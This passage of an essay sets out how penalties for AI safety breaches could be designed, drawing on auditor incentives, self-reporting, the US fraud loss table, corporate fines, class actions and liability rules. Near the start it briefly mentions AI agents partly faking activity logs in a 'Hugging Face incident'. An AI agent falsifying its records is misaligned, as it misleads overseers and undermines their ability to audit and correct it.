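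An outside auditor with access to test results, internal messages and the models themselves could find breaches that never become public. But auditors' incentives affect what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, some factories instead had auditors who were randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. An auditor who depends on an AI developer for next year's contract has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors whom factories chose and paid. Auditors also need records that the models can't alter, unlike the activity logs that agents partly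 faked in the Hugging Face incident.

Employees often know of a breach long before auditors do. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. But a reward probably matters at AI companies, where many employees own shares that would lose value if they reported a serious violation. A share of an $800 million fine could more than cover that loss, which protection from dismissal does not address.

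Regulators will still need to estimate how many violations they miss. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) estimates that only a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. It bases this on the extra frauds that came to light after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, when its former clients came under unusually close scrutiny. An AI regulator could make a similar estimate by inspecting a few randomly chosen models in much greater depth and comparing the results with what its usual methods had found.

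### Lower fines for companies that report themselves

The cheapest way to detect a hidden breach is to have the developer report it. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out when a violator would do so. A risk-neutral company that has already broken a rule reports it if

fine for a reported breach ≤ detection probability × fine for a hidden breach.

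In the worked example, the harm-based fine is $2 billion and the detection probability is 25%. A developer that hides the missing safeguard expects to pay $500 million, so it will report the breach if doing so reduces the fine to $500 million or slightly less. This 75% discount barely weakens deterrence, because a developer deciding whether to buy the safeguard expects a breach to cost about $500 million whether or not it plans to report it. The regulator saves the cost of investigating and learns about the fault while there may still be time to correct it.

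The discount can be too generous. If reporting brought full immunity, a developer could skip the safeguard for a year, save $200 million, then report the breach and pay nothing. The fine for a reported breach therefore has to be more than the $200 million saving. Any amount between $200 million and $500 million would both deter the breach and make reporting worthwhile.

That range disappears if the detection probability is too low. At 2.5%, a developer that hides the breach expects to pay $50 million, so it would report only if the fine for a reported breach were $50 million or less, and a fine that small wouldn't deter it from skipping the safeguard. Self-reporting therefore depends on inspectors, auditors and whistleblowers who could expose a company that stayed silent.

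Paper mills had a strong reason to report honestly, since intentional misreporting was a crime for which employees could go to prison. Shimshack and Ward tested for cheating by checking whether mills reported more violations in months when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference. This test would have missed a mill that briefly cut its pollution for the visit, and inspectors had to discuss their plans with the mill's managers beforehand.

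Kaplow and Shavell's condition also needs an adjustment if reporting a breach exposes a company to lawsuits or lost business. Suppose these other losses come to the same amount whether the company confesses or gets caught. It will then report only if

fine for a reported breach ≤ detection probability × fine for a hidden breach − (1 − detection probability) × other losses.

If the developer faces other losses of $400 million, the highest fine at which it would report falls from $500 million to $200 million, just enough to cancel its saving. If the other losses exceed about $667 million, it won't report even with no fine. The publicity that Johnson found so effective at preventing violations can therefore discourage companies from admitting them. Keeping reports confidential for a time would help, but it would weaken deterrence somewhat.

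### Fines for failing to report an incident

An incident report may reveal an earlier breach, so the fine for failing to report has to outweigh what the developer would lose by reporting. Suppose reporting an incident would reveal the missing safeguard, and the developer would still owe the full $2 billion fine for it. Ignoring other losses, reporting costs a certain $2 billion, while hiding the incident brings a 25% chance of paying $2 billion plus the fine for not reporting. That second fine would have to be at least $6 billion to make the developer report. If the law instead cut the fine for a reported breach to just under $500 million, the developer would report even without a separate fine for not reporting.

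A developer may want to hide an embarrassing incident even when it involved no earlier breach. If the company would lose $10 million in business once the incident is known, and the chance of discovery is 25%, the fine for not reporting must be at least $30 million. At a 5% chance, it must be at least $190 million. Neither figure depends on how much harm the missing report does, so a regulator can set this fine without valuing the lost information.

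A fine that accumulates daily can be too small to force disclosure and still discourage a company from confessing late. Federal car-safety rules set a fine of up to $27,874 a day for failing to provide required information. A carmaker that hid one report for a year would owe at most $10.2 million for that violation, too little to force out the embarrassing report in the last example. But a company that is 300 days late would be certain to owe a fine, of up to $8.4 million, if it came forward, and would have a good chance of paying nothing if it stayed silent. To persuade it to report, the regulator would have to forgive most of the accumulated fine.

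## Sentencing by dollar loss: the US fraud table

American judges have nearly forty years of experience with punishment that rises with harm. When a federal judge sentences someone for fraud, guideline §2B1.1 converts the features of the crime into points, and the points into a recommended prison term. In a large case, most of the points come from the loss table, which adds more points for larger dollar losses. Like a harm-based fine, the table ties the penalty to the damage, but it does not adjust for the chance of getting caught.

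### From a loss to a prison term

The US Sentencing Commission, an independent agency in the judicial branch, writes the guidelines. A judge starts with a base level of 7 for crimes with a maximum sentence of 20 years or more, such as wire fraud, and 6 for the rest. This rule already appears in the Commission's *2005 Federal Sentencing Guidelines*. The judge then adds levels for the loss and for other features of the crime, such as the number of victims, and subtracts some for a guilty plea. A separate sentencing table gives a range in months based on the total and the offender's criminal record.

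The next table shows how many levels each loss adds. The new thresholds come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026). The last column, from the Commission's *Proposed Amendments on Economic Crimes Guidelines*, shows how many people were sentenced in each old tier in fiscal year 2024.

| Old tier: loss above | New tier: loss above | Levels added | People sentenced, 2024 (old tiers) |
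|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 0 | 545 |
| $6,500 | $9,000 | 2 | 198 |
| $15,000 | $20,000 | 4 | 479 |
| $40,000 | $55,000 | 6 | 553 |
| $95,000 | $150,000 | 8 | 396 |
| $150,000 | $200,000 | 10 | 483 |
| $250,000 | $350,000 | 12 | 638 |
| $550,000 | $750,000 | 14 | 679 |
| $1.5 million | $2 million | 16 | 432 |
| $3.5 million | $5 million | 18 | 300 |
| $9.5 million | $15 million | 20 | 136 |
| $25 million | $35 million | 22 | 66 |
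| $65 million | $90 million | 24 | 26 |
| $150 million | $200 million | 26 | 9 |
| $250 million | $350 million | 28 | 4 |
| $550 million | $750 million | 30 | 3 |

More than half of these 4,947 people were sentenced for losses of $250,000 or less, and only 16 for losses above $150 million, so the table is mostly used to sentence fairly small frauds.

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company tells a dozen investors that its model passed a safety test that the company never ran. She supports the claim with forged reports from a sham testing firm. The lie comes out, the investors lose money, and a jury convicts her of one count of wire fraud. She has no criminal record. The table shows her sentence under the new thresholds for two sizes of loss, leaving aside a two-level reduction that some first offenders receive.

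| Step | Loss of $300,000 | Loss of $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Base level for wire fraud | 7 | 7 |
| Loss | +10 | +26 |
| Ten or more victims | +2 | +2 |
| Sophisticated means | +2 | +2 |
| Total | 21 | 37 |
| Recommended range | 37–46 months | 210–262 months |

The maximum sentence for one count of wire fraud is 20 years, so the judge in the second case could not impose more than 240 months. The executive told the same lie in both cases and put the same effort into hiding it, but the larger loss raises the sentence from about three years to at least seventeen.

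Even so, the sentence rises much more slowly than the loss. A loss a thousand times as large brings a prison term less than six times as long. Prison terms could hardly rise in proportion to the loss, because a term a thousand times as long would last more than 3,000 years.

### When loss outweighs everything else

Critics of the table object that it gives too much weight to one number. Richard Adelson, the defendant in *United States v. Adelson* (2006), was president of Impath, a cancer-testing company that had falsified its accounts. He joined the fraud late. The share price collapsed when the fraud came to light, and the shareholders' losses alone added more than 20 levels. The guidelines recommended life in prison, but the maximum sentences for his crimes capped the total at 85 years. Judge Jed Rakoff sentenced him to three and a half years and ordered him to pay $50 million in restitution.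 Rakoff complained that the guidelines put huge weight on easily measured quantities, such as dollars lost or the amount of drugs, without explaining why they should matter so much.

Adelson's total was also high because several enhancements measured much the same thing. A large fraud at a listed company nearly always involves an officer or director, and it nearly always has many victims because such companies have many shareholders. Adelson received extra levels for both, on top of the levels for the loss. In 2015 the Commission softened the victim enhancement by giving more weight to the number of victims who suffered serious financial hardship than to the total number. But hardship also tends to grow with the loss, so some double counting remains.

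In *United States v. Gupta* (2012), the recommended sentence depended largely on trading profit that the defendant did not directly receive. Rajat Gupta, a director of the bank Goldman Sachs, passed boardroom secrets to a hedge fund manager, who traded on them. The insider trading guideline uses the fraud table's levels but counts the gain from the trades instead of a loss. The hedge fund's gain of about $5 million added 18 levels. Gupta's betrayal of the board's trust added only 2, though Rakoff, again the judge, saw that betrayal as the heart of the crime. The recommended range was 78 to 97 months, and Rakoff imposed 24 months and a $5 million fine.

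Judges can do this because the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. According to The Federal Docket, a legal news site, about 32% of federal sentences in the Commission's data for 2025 were variances, in which the judge sentences outside the recommended range. That figure covers all federal crimes, including drug and immigration offences, so it doesn't show how often judges reject the loss table.

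Adelson and Gupta were also lucky that their judge, Rakoff, is a well-known critic of the guidelines. Other judges follow them more closely. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, received 135 months in 2022, the bottom of a recommended range of 135 to 168 months. The judge had put the loss to investors at $121 million. Theranos had also given patients unreliable test results, but the jury convicted her only of defrauding investors. So the danger to patients, which many people would consider the worst thing about the company, had little effect on the length of her sentence.

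### Losses that never happened

Under the guideline, "loss" means the actual loss or the intended loss, whichever is greater. If only actual losses counted, a swindler the police caught just before the money moved would get the same sentence as someone who had stolen a few hundred dollars.

But intended losses can be enormous, because anyone can attempt an enormous fraud. In *United States v. Corsey* (2013), a group of men had made a clumsy attempt to swindle $3 billion from an investor who did not exist, so nobody lost anything. The trial judge still used $3 billion as the loss and gave the defendants who later appealed the maximum sentence of 20 years each. An appeals court overturned the sentences because the judge had not explained them properly. One of the appeals judges, Stefan Underhill, added that the loss guideline was fundamentally flawed, and that the flaws were worse when the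 whole loss was intended rather than actual.

Until 2024, the rule on intended loss appeared only in the Commission's commentary. *United States v. Banks* (2022) concerned an attempted fraud on a currency-trading firm that lost nothing. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that "loss" in the guideline meant actual loss. The Commission responded by moving the rule into the guideline itself, so intended loss now counts across the country.

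### Cliffs and arguments about them

The table rises in steps, so a small difference in loss can have a large effect. Steptoe, a law firm, gives the example of a defendant whose offence level rose by two because the loss was $6,600 and the first threshold was then $6,500.

The jumps are larger further up the table, because the same two levels add more months to a long sentence. If the executive's investors had lost exactly $200 million, her recommended range would have been 168 to 210 months. One more dollar would raise it to 210 to 262 months, adding three and a half years to the minimum. The range would then stay the same until the loss passed $350 million.

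This gives both sides a reason to dispute the loss figure, often with expert witnesses. In a securities case, they must work out how much of a fall in the share price came from the fraud rather than from bad news about the business or the market. The dispute can take up much of the sentencing hearing even if everyone agrees on what the defendant did.

### Why the table has defenders

Congress set up the Commission in the 1980s largely because judges were giving very different sentences for similar crimes. A dollar figure limits that variation because judges can usually agree, at least roughly, on who stole more, even if they disagree about which fraudster is more wicked. Rakoff's sentence in *Adelson* was surely closer to the right answer than 85 years, but nothing in the guidelines would have led another judge to the same figure, and a judge who thought fifteen years was fair could have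 defended that too.

Money is also a fairly good measure of the harm from ordinary fraud. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Data Briefing* (2026) examined court records for 7,309 victims of people sentenced under this guideline. About 94% had recorded economic harm, 4% psychological or emotional harm, and 1% bodily injury, while about 0.1% had died. The records probably leave out a lot of distress, though they would rarely omit a death.

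The rising scale also provides marginal deterrence, since stealing more brings a longer sentence. Offenders who cause larger losses are often more to blame, because stealing $5 million usually takes more planning, lies and time than stealing $5,000.

These arguments are most convincing in the middle of the table, where most defendants are and where the loss is usually money that somebody took. They are much weaker when the loss is a fall in share price or an intended theft that never happened. Serious AI violations would mostly resemble these weaker cases, because their harm is usually either zero or very large, and much of it would be injury and death.

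### The 2026 amendments

In April 2026 the Commission voted unanimously to raise the loss thresholds to account for inflation (Bishop, 2026, *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*), the first such adjustment since 2015. The lowest threshold rose from $6,500 to $9,000 and the highest from $550 million to $750 million.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission multiplied each threshold by 1.36 and then rounded it, and the rounding had some odd effects. The $95,000 threshold would have become $129,200, but the Commission rounds amounts above $100,000 to the nearest $50,000, so it became $150,000. That moved the entire old tier starting at $95,000 down two levels. In 2024, 396 people were in that tier. Across the table, 37% of the people sentenced that year would have had a lower offence level under the new thresholds. The Commission estimates that a two-level reduction generally lowers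 the recommended range by about 25%.

The Commission did not adopt its more ambitious proposal to cut the sixteen tiers to eight. Fewer thresholds would have meant fewer disputes about loss, but much more would have been at stake in each, because most of the proposed steps were four levels and a four-level difference changes the sentencing range by about half.

The Commission also left out a proposal to add two to four levels if victims suffered substantial non-economic harm, such as physical injury, emotional trauma or invasion of privacy. This change would have mattered more for AI, since a chatbot can cause all of these harms without taking any of the victims' money.

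The Commission's text keeps all sixteen tiers of the loss table and does not shift attention to non-economic injury, but some law firms told their clients otherwise. Benesch's *New Sentencing Guidelines for Economic Crimes Effective November 1, 2026* (2026) reported that the new rules shift some attention to non-economic injury, and Baker Donelson's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Approves Sweeping Guideline Amendments* described a simplified loss table.

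The U.S. Sentencing Commission's official notice, *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2026), gives 1 November 2026 as the amendments' effective date. Amendments take effect automatically unless Congress passes a law to stop them. Congress did that in 1995, but there is no sign that it did so this year. Law360's *Why Wait?* reports that some defendants' lawyers persuaded judges to take the coming changes into account early.

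More changes may follow. The Federal Docket reports that the Commission's first priority for 2026–27 is to review the guidelines as a whole, including which provisions actually distinguish more blameworthy offenders from less blameworthy ones.

### Fines on companies

A company can't go to prison, so Chapter 8 of the guidelines has a separate formula for corporate fines. The judge first finds the base fine, which is the greatest of three amounts:

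- a sum from a table, which depends on the offence level;
- the company's gain from the crime; and
- the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

The 2026 amendments raised the sums in the table, which now run from $10,000 at level 6 or below to $200 million at level 38 or above. For crimes committed before 1 November 2026, judges must use the older sums.

The judge then multiplies the base fine by a factor based on the company's culpability score, which starts at 5. The score rises by up to 5 points if senior managers took part in the crime or tolerated it, with more points for bigger companies. It rises by 3 if the company obstructed the investigation, and falls by 3 if it had an effective compliance programme. A score of 5 gives a multiplier between 1 and 2, and a score of 10 or more gives one between 2 and 4. At a score of zero, the multiplier can be as low as 0.05.

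Suppose the executive's company has 5,000 employees and its investors lost $300 million. The table gives $150 million for an offence level of 37. If the company gained less than $300 million, the loss is the largest of the three amounts and becomes the base fine. The score is 10, because the company is large and its top management was involved, so the range is $600 million to $1.2 billion. But a separate federal statute generally limits the fine for one count to twice the gain or twice the loss, whichever is greater, which here is $600 million.

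The formula lowers the fine range for companies that confess. If this one had promptly reported the crime, cooperated and accepted responsibility, its score would have fallen by 5 and the bottom of its range would have been $300 million. A company that stays silent can still take 2 points off its score by cooperating once it is caught, and the bottom of its range would then be $480 million. By Kaplow and Shavell's rule for self-reporting, confessing lowers the expected fine only if the chance of detection is above 300/480, or about 63%. Few hidden breaches at an AI company would be that easy to find. Prosecutors can offer more, for example by agreeing not to bring charges, and they would often need to.

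Chapter 8 bases its multiplier on how blameworthy the company is, whereas a harm-based fine bases it on the chance of escaping detection. A careful company with a good compliance programme therefore gets a low multiplier even if its crime was almost impossible to detect. Even the maximum multiplier of 4 is high enough only for violations that regulators detect at least a quarter of the time.

Gain is a more promising basis for fines, because a court can fine a company for its gain even when nobody has suffered a loss. Chapter 8 counts cost savings as gain. Suppose Congress made it a federal crime to leave out the safeguard in the worked example, and applied this formula. The $200 million saving would become the base fine, and a multiplier of 4 would bring the fine to $800 million, the smallest fine that deters at a 25% chance of detection. But the statutory limit of twice the gain would reduce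 the fine to $400 million, so the developer would expect to pay $100 million a year and would still profit from skipping the safeguard.

If the court can't calculate the saving without unduly complicating the case, the limit drops to the ordinary maximum for a company of $500,000 for each felony, which is about five minutes' revenue for the developer in the example.

Another reason to be careful about copying Chapter 8 is that its fine formula covers fraud, bribery and price-fixing but leaves out most pollution crimes and most food and drug crimes. Judges set fines for these omitted crimes by weighing general factors such as the seriousness of the offence and the company's finances. The omitted crimes are the ones that most resemble a breach of an AI safety duty, since they often endanger people without causing a loss that is easy to measure in dollars.

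### What a loss scale would do to AI violations

The fraud guideline would apply to an AI developer's staff only if they committed a federal crime such as fraud, and most safety violations are not crimes. Legislators could borrow its method of tying penalties to dollar loss for a new offence or a scale of civil fines, but it would work badly for both diffuse and catastrophic harms.

A dangerous breach that caused no loss would stay at or near the base level of 7, where the recommended range for a first offender is 0 to 6 months. The fraud guideline has an enhancement for knowingly or recklessly risking death or serious injury, which adds two levels and raises the total to at least 14. At level 14, the range for a first offender is 15 to 21 months, about the same as for a simple fraud of $150,000. The enhancement is the same whether the offender endangered one person or a million.

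At the other end, the loss table has no further tiers above $750 million, which is less than the $1 billion that California's law treats as catastrophic. A $1 billion accident and the $500 billion catastrophe in the worked example would both add 30 levels. Lawmakers could add more tiers, but the sentencing table ends with life imprisonment at level 43. If the loss tiers kept widening at their present average rate, a $500 billion loss would add about 46 levels, enough on its own for a life sentence.

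Luck would make the difference between these two ends. In the earlier example, two developers skip the same safety test, and one developer's model later shuts down a hospital network. Under a scale based only on realised loss, the manager responsible for that model could expect perhaps more than seventeen years and the other manager a few months at most, though both made the same decision.

Repairing the guideline by counting the loss that a violation risked, as it already counts the loss that a fraudster intended, would repeat the problem in *Corsey* in a worse form. The defendants in that case at least wanted the $3 billion, whereas a developer that skips a test usually hopes nothing will go wrong. A prosecutor could describe a disastrous outcome for almost any serious breach at a frontier developer, so nearly every case would land in the top tier and the scale would no longer separate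 bad violations from terrible ones.

Multiplying the risked loss by its probability would be fairer. In the worked example, leaving out the safeguard for a year adds $500 million to expected harm, which would add 28 levels to the base level of 7 and bring the recommended minimum to 168 months. If the court underestimated the risk tenfold, it would put the expected harm at $50 million and the minimum would fall to 87 months, while a tenfold overestimate would raise the minimum to 210 months. Experts would have to argue in court about tiny probabilities, with many years of someone's life depending on the answer. Fourteen years also seems far too long for a decision that had a 99.9% chance of making no difference to whether a catastrophe happened that year.

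Broad tiers do have the advantage of making penalties less sensitive to errors in estimating risk. A tenfold underestimate of the risk cuts a harm-based fine by 90%, but it cuts this prison sentence by only about half. Legislators could set fines the same way, using a few wide bands instead of an exact multiple of an uncertain estimate. But a penalty that rises more slowly than the harm will deter the worst violations too little, unless it is already high enough in the lower bands. It would be safer to assign violations to bands by what the developer did, such as skipping a required test or lying about the result, because a court can establish that without estimating the chance of a disaster.

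## Harms spread thinly over many people

A court can establish that a developer skipped a test without knowing what anyone lost as a result. But to collect damages, people must come forward and prove their losses. Those who lost only a few dollars rarely will, so the threat of damages gives the developer little reason to take care.

### Why so few victims sue

In September 2025 a jury found that Google had collected data from people's apps after they switched off a setting that appeared to allow it. The users could win only because they sued together, since damages came to about $4 for each of the roughly 98 million phones in the case, according to Fortune (2025).

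A victim must also show who caused the loss, and sometimes the only evidence is statistical. Several states accuse ChatGPT of encouraging paranoia, for example. Suppose a chatbot raises the number of its 10 million users who have a serious depressive episode in a year from 500,000 (5%) to 550,000 (5.5%). American civil courts generally require a plaintiff to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, but the probability that the chatbot caused any one person's episode is only 1 in 11. All 550,000 people could lose in court, even though the chatbot caused 50,000 of the episodes.

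The harm may also have come from any of several developers. If language models make convincing scam messages easier to write, more people will lose money to scams, but a victim usually can't tell whether a model wrote the message, let alone which company's model.

### A $5 loss

Suppose a developer breaks a privacy rule and 20 million users lose $5 each, or $100 million in total. They win a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, but each user has to file a claim to collect. If 1% do so, the developer pays 200,000 × $5 = $1 million for $100 million of harm. To make it pay for the whole harm, the court would have to multiply each payment by 1 / 0.01 = 100 and give each claimant $500. This is the same correction as dividing a fine by the probability of detection.

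A claims rate of 1% is low but not absurd. The US Federal Trade Commission studied 149 class action settlements in *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019). Among those that required claims, the median rate was 9%. The average weighted by the number of people notified was 4%, and it fell to about 3% where administrators notified people mainly by email, as an AI company probably would. At 3%, the developer in the example would pay $3 million and the right multiplier would be 33.

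Multiplying each payment is risky because the court has to guess the claims rate. If it awarded $500 per claimant, expecting 1% of users to claim, and 5% did, the developer would pay $500 million instead of $100 million. It is safer to fix the total at $100 million and divide it among the claimants. The developer could also pay users without waiting for claims, since it has their account details. In FTC cases, 67% of people cashed the cheques the agency sent them, while only 5% to 20% responded when they had to apply. According to the FTC's 2024 report on refunds, most of its court orders send the money to the Treasury if refunds would be too small to be meaningful. Paying the Treasury doesn't help the victims, but it deters violations just as well.

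All this assumes that someone can bring a class action. Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator one at a time, and the Supreme Court has generally upheld such terms since 2011.

### One violation or a thousand

Some legislators have tried to make small claims worth bringing by setting a fixed sum per violation. Suppose each user in the example could claim $1,000 for the $5 loss, and one user in 200 sued. The developer would pay 100,000 × $1,000 = $100 million, which equals the total harm, because each $1,000 covers the losses of the user who sued and 199 who didn't. But if one user brought a class action for all 20 million, the developer would owe $20 billion. Fixed sums and class actions both correct for users who don't sue, so combining them can correct for the same problem twice.

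The total also depends on what the law counts as one violation (the counting unit). Every row of the table assumes that the breach involved one model, lasted 100 days, affected 50 conversations per user and caused $100 million in harm.

| Counting unit | Number of violations | Total at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | $1,000 |
| Day | 100 | $100,000 |
| User | 20 million | $20 billion |
| Conversation | 1 billion | $1 trillion |

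Illinois has tried two units for counting violations. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 restricts how companies collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023) gives the fixed sums as $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Latrina Cothron sued her employer, the fast-food chain White Castle, over its fingerprint scans. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023) that a new claim arose with every scan. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers, or about $1.8 million each. Counting one violation per worker would have made the total at most $47.5 million.

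Collecting a person's fingerprint creates a lasting risk because they can't change it if it's stolen, but the thousandth scan adds almost nothing to that risk. White Castle's potential $17 billion liability mostly reflected how long people had worked there and how often they had used the scanner.

The court said that damages under the act were discretionary and cited an earlier ruling that a judge could set an award large enough to compensate and deter without destroying the business, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2023). It also urged the legislature to reconsider the issue. In August 2024 Illinois limited each person to one recovery, and in April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases already pending. One plaintiff in those cases had alleged about 1,500 scans, worth up to $7.5 million, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies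 Retroactively*, and can now recover at most $5,000.

A judge's discretion does little to relieve the pressure to settle, because a company can't know before trial how the judge will use it. For White Castle, even a 1% chance of a $17 billion award had an expected cost of $170 million, more than three times the most the company could owe under the new rule.

Under the new rule, an employer that has unlawfully scanned a worker's finger once owes nothing extra for continuing, so one that stops after a day may owe as much as one that carries on for years. Legislators could restore some incentive to stop by setting a sum per person that rises with the length of the breach, up to a limit.

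### Half a million books

American copyright law sets damages per work, which is a more sensible unit, but a court can normally award anything from $750 to $150,000 for each one, with the top of the range for wilful infringement. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for downloading millions of books from two pirate libraries. Anthropic warned that paying $150,000 for each of five million books, a total of $750 billion, would be ruinous.

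Judge William Alsup let the authors sue as a class anyway. His *Order on Class Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) follows earlier rulings that the size of a defendant's potential liability is no reason to refuse a class action. Otherwise, Alsup reasoned, the more a company copied, the safer it would be from a class action. But he allowed only one recovery for a book that Anthropic had taken from both libraries.

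Anthropic asked for an immediate appeal, arguing that the decision put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle regardless of the merits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). It expected at most $5 billion in revenue that year. A losing defendant usually needs an appeal bond to postpone payment while it appeals, and Anthropic's finance chief said the company was very unlikely to obtain one for the full amount, PPC Land reported. The plaintiff authors replied that an agreement capped the bond at $5 billion, according to Mealey's *Class Responds To Anthropic, Amici's Attempt At Immediate Appeal* (2025).

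The two sides settled that August for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of the 482,460 works on the final list. The statutory range for that many works was $362 million to $72 billion, so Anthropic paid four times the usual minimum but only 2% of the maximum. If it thought there was even a 2% chance of the maximum award, that alone made settling worthwhile.

At $30 each, one copy of every work would have cost about $14 million, roughly a hundredth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in the settlement. The price of a copy may understate the harm, since an owner might have charged much more for a licence. A multiplier of 100 would also be justified if only one such infringement in a hundred were detected. But the statute doesn't require a court to make that calculation.

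Some authors objected that $1.5 billion was too little. A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, rejected their objections in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), partly because a multi-billion-dollar verdict might not have survived. Courts have warned that statutory damages for a very large class can violate the constitutional right to due process. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), for example, a company faced $925 million in damages for 1.85 million unlawful phone calls, at the minimum of $500 each. A federal appeals court held that even a minimum sum can become unconstitutionally large when multiplied so many times, and told the trial judge to reconsider. Because judges tend to apply the limit only after a verdict, and nobody knows in advance where it lies, both sides have a reason to settle.

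Copyright owners claimed 91% of the works on the list, ten times the FTC's median rate. They had more at stake than most class members do, especially some publishers. Bloomsbury alone had 14,087 titles on the list, worth about $21 million to it, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The settlement total was also fixed, so money for unclaimed works goes to the owners who did claim. The named owners of registered books are much easier to compensate than 20 million chatbot users.

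### Estimating harm from a sample

A regulator does not need a counting unit if it estimates the total harm and bases the fine on that. In the $5 example, it could study 2,000 randomly chosen users. If their average loss was $5, with a standard deviation of $20, the 95% confidence interval for the total would be about $82 million to $118 million. That is accurate enough for a fine, and a sample of the same size would estimate the average just as precisely for 200 million users.

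In class actions, defendants can object to what the Supreme Court in 2011 called "Trial by Formula". Alsup described this as studying some class members, assuming the same happened to the rest, and giving the company no chance to rebut the assumption. A fine should be less open to this objection, because the money goes to the state and the court doesn't have to decide what any individual is owed. For small financial losses, a public fine based on a sample is probably the best remedy available.

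Sampling works badly if a few people bear most of the loss. If the $100 million consisted of $500,000 losses to 200 of the 20 million users, a sample of 2,000 would miss all 200 victims 98% of the time, and the regulator would conclude that the breach had done no harm. Each victim, however, would have lost enough to justify the cost of suing.

Sampling also works badly when nobody knows what a loss is worth. The plaintiffs in the Google case asked for $31 billion, or more than $300 per phone, and the jury awarded about $4 per phone. A larger sample of users would not have settled that disagreement.

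### Taking the profit

Disgorgement is an order to hand over the profit from a breach. It suits diffuse harm because the court doesn't have to value anyone's loss. After the verdict against Google, the plaintiffs also asked for $2.36 billion in profits. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). He held that ordinary damages were an adequate remedy, because the plaintiffs could have won enough that way if they had persuaded the jury.

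He also rejected their estimate of the profit. The data helped Google show advertisers which ads had led someone to buy a product or download an app. The plaintiffs' expert had counted all the money spent on ads that had such a result, but advertisers spent that money before Google measured anything. The right figure was how much less they would have spent if Google had not had the data. This could have been much smaller, since about 80% of advertisers also used other companies' tracking services. The $425 million verdict still stands after Google failed for a second time to overturn it in late August 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026).

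An AI developer's profit could be even harder to isolate. If a company trained a model on unlawfully collected conversations mixed with vast amounts of other text, a court would have to estimate how much worse the model would have been without them, and how much less customers would have paid for it. Bonta may face a similar problem in seeking the profits from OpenAI's conduct, because a hacking test doesn't directly produce revenue.

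The amount a violator saved by omitting a safeguard is easier to establish. But violators often escape detection, so if a court took back only that saving (disgorgement), violations would still be profitable on average. To remove the expected profit, the court would have to divide the saving by the probability of detection, which would turn disgorgement into a fine based on the violator's gain.

### Sharing the bill by risk or by market

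Under proportional liability, a developer pays each injured person in proportion to the probability that it caused the injury. Suppose each depressive episode in the earlier example does $10,000 of harm. Each of the 550,000 people would receive one-eleventh of that, or $909. The total, $500 million, equals the harm from the 50,000 extra episodes. The developer pays the right amount overall, even though each person receives too much or too little.

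The calculation depends on how many episodes would have happened anyway. If 5.25% of users would have had an episode without the chatbot, instead of 5%, the chatbot did only half as much harm. People who feel low may also use chatbots more, so heavy users could have more episodes even if the chatbot was harmless. A developer could resolve much of this uncertainty by giving a new version to a random half of its users and comparing the two groups. But the developer has little reason to run this experiment if the result could cost it $500 million, so regulators would probably have to require it.

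Market-share liability applies when a product clearly caused an injury but nobody knows which company made the product. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Many companies had sold DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of the women's daughters later developed cancer, and they couldn't find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The court allowed them to recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of the market, unless the manufacturer could prove that it had not made the pills.

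Dividing damages by market share was reasonable because the companies had all made the drug to the same formula. AI models differ much more. Suppose developer A has 80% of the market and blocks 95% of requests to write scam messages, while developer B has 20% and blocks none. If scammers divide their requests between the two as other users do, then of every 100 requests, 4 succeed with A and 20 succeed with B. A's model writes one-sixth of the scam messages, but A would owe 80% of the damages. B would also have little reason to improve, because adding a filter that reduced fraud losses by $10 million would lower its own bill by only $2 million.

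A better rule would divide the bill in proportion to added risk, meaning each model's use multiplied by its failure rate. A would then owe one-sixth. To apply this rule, regulators would have to test every model and know how much people use it. They cannot know that for a model that anyone can download and run privately.

### A charge per unit of risk

A government could also charge developers for risk as they create it, much as some governments tax pollution. Suppose tests show that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 100,000, and that each case does $500 of harm on average. The right charge is half a cent per conversation, or $10 million for two billion conversations. Nobody has to sue or prove a breach. A developer that halves its error rate halves its bill, so it has a reason to keep improving even after it meets the legal minimum.

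This fits Cooter's case for a price, since the government can estimate the harm but doesn't know how much people should use chatbots. The estimate must be accurate, however. If the real error rate is three times the rate in the tests, the developer pays for only a third of the harm. The developer would also have an incentive to train the model to do well on the tests. Regulators could reduce these problems by measuring errors in a random sample of real conversations, if they could protect users' privacy, but they could still charge only for the kinds of error they had thought to look for.

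## The fines in AI safety laws and bills

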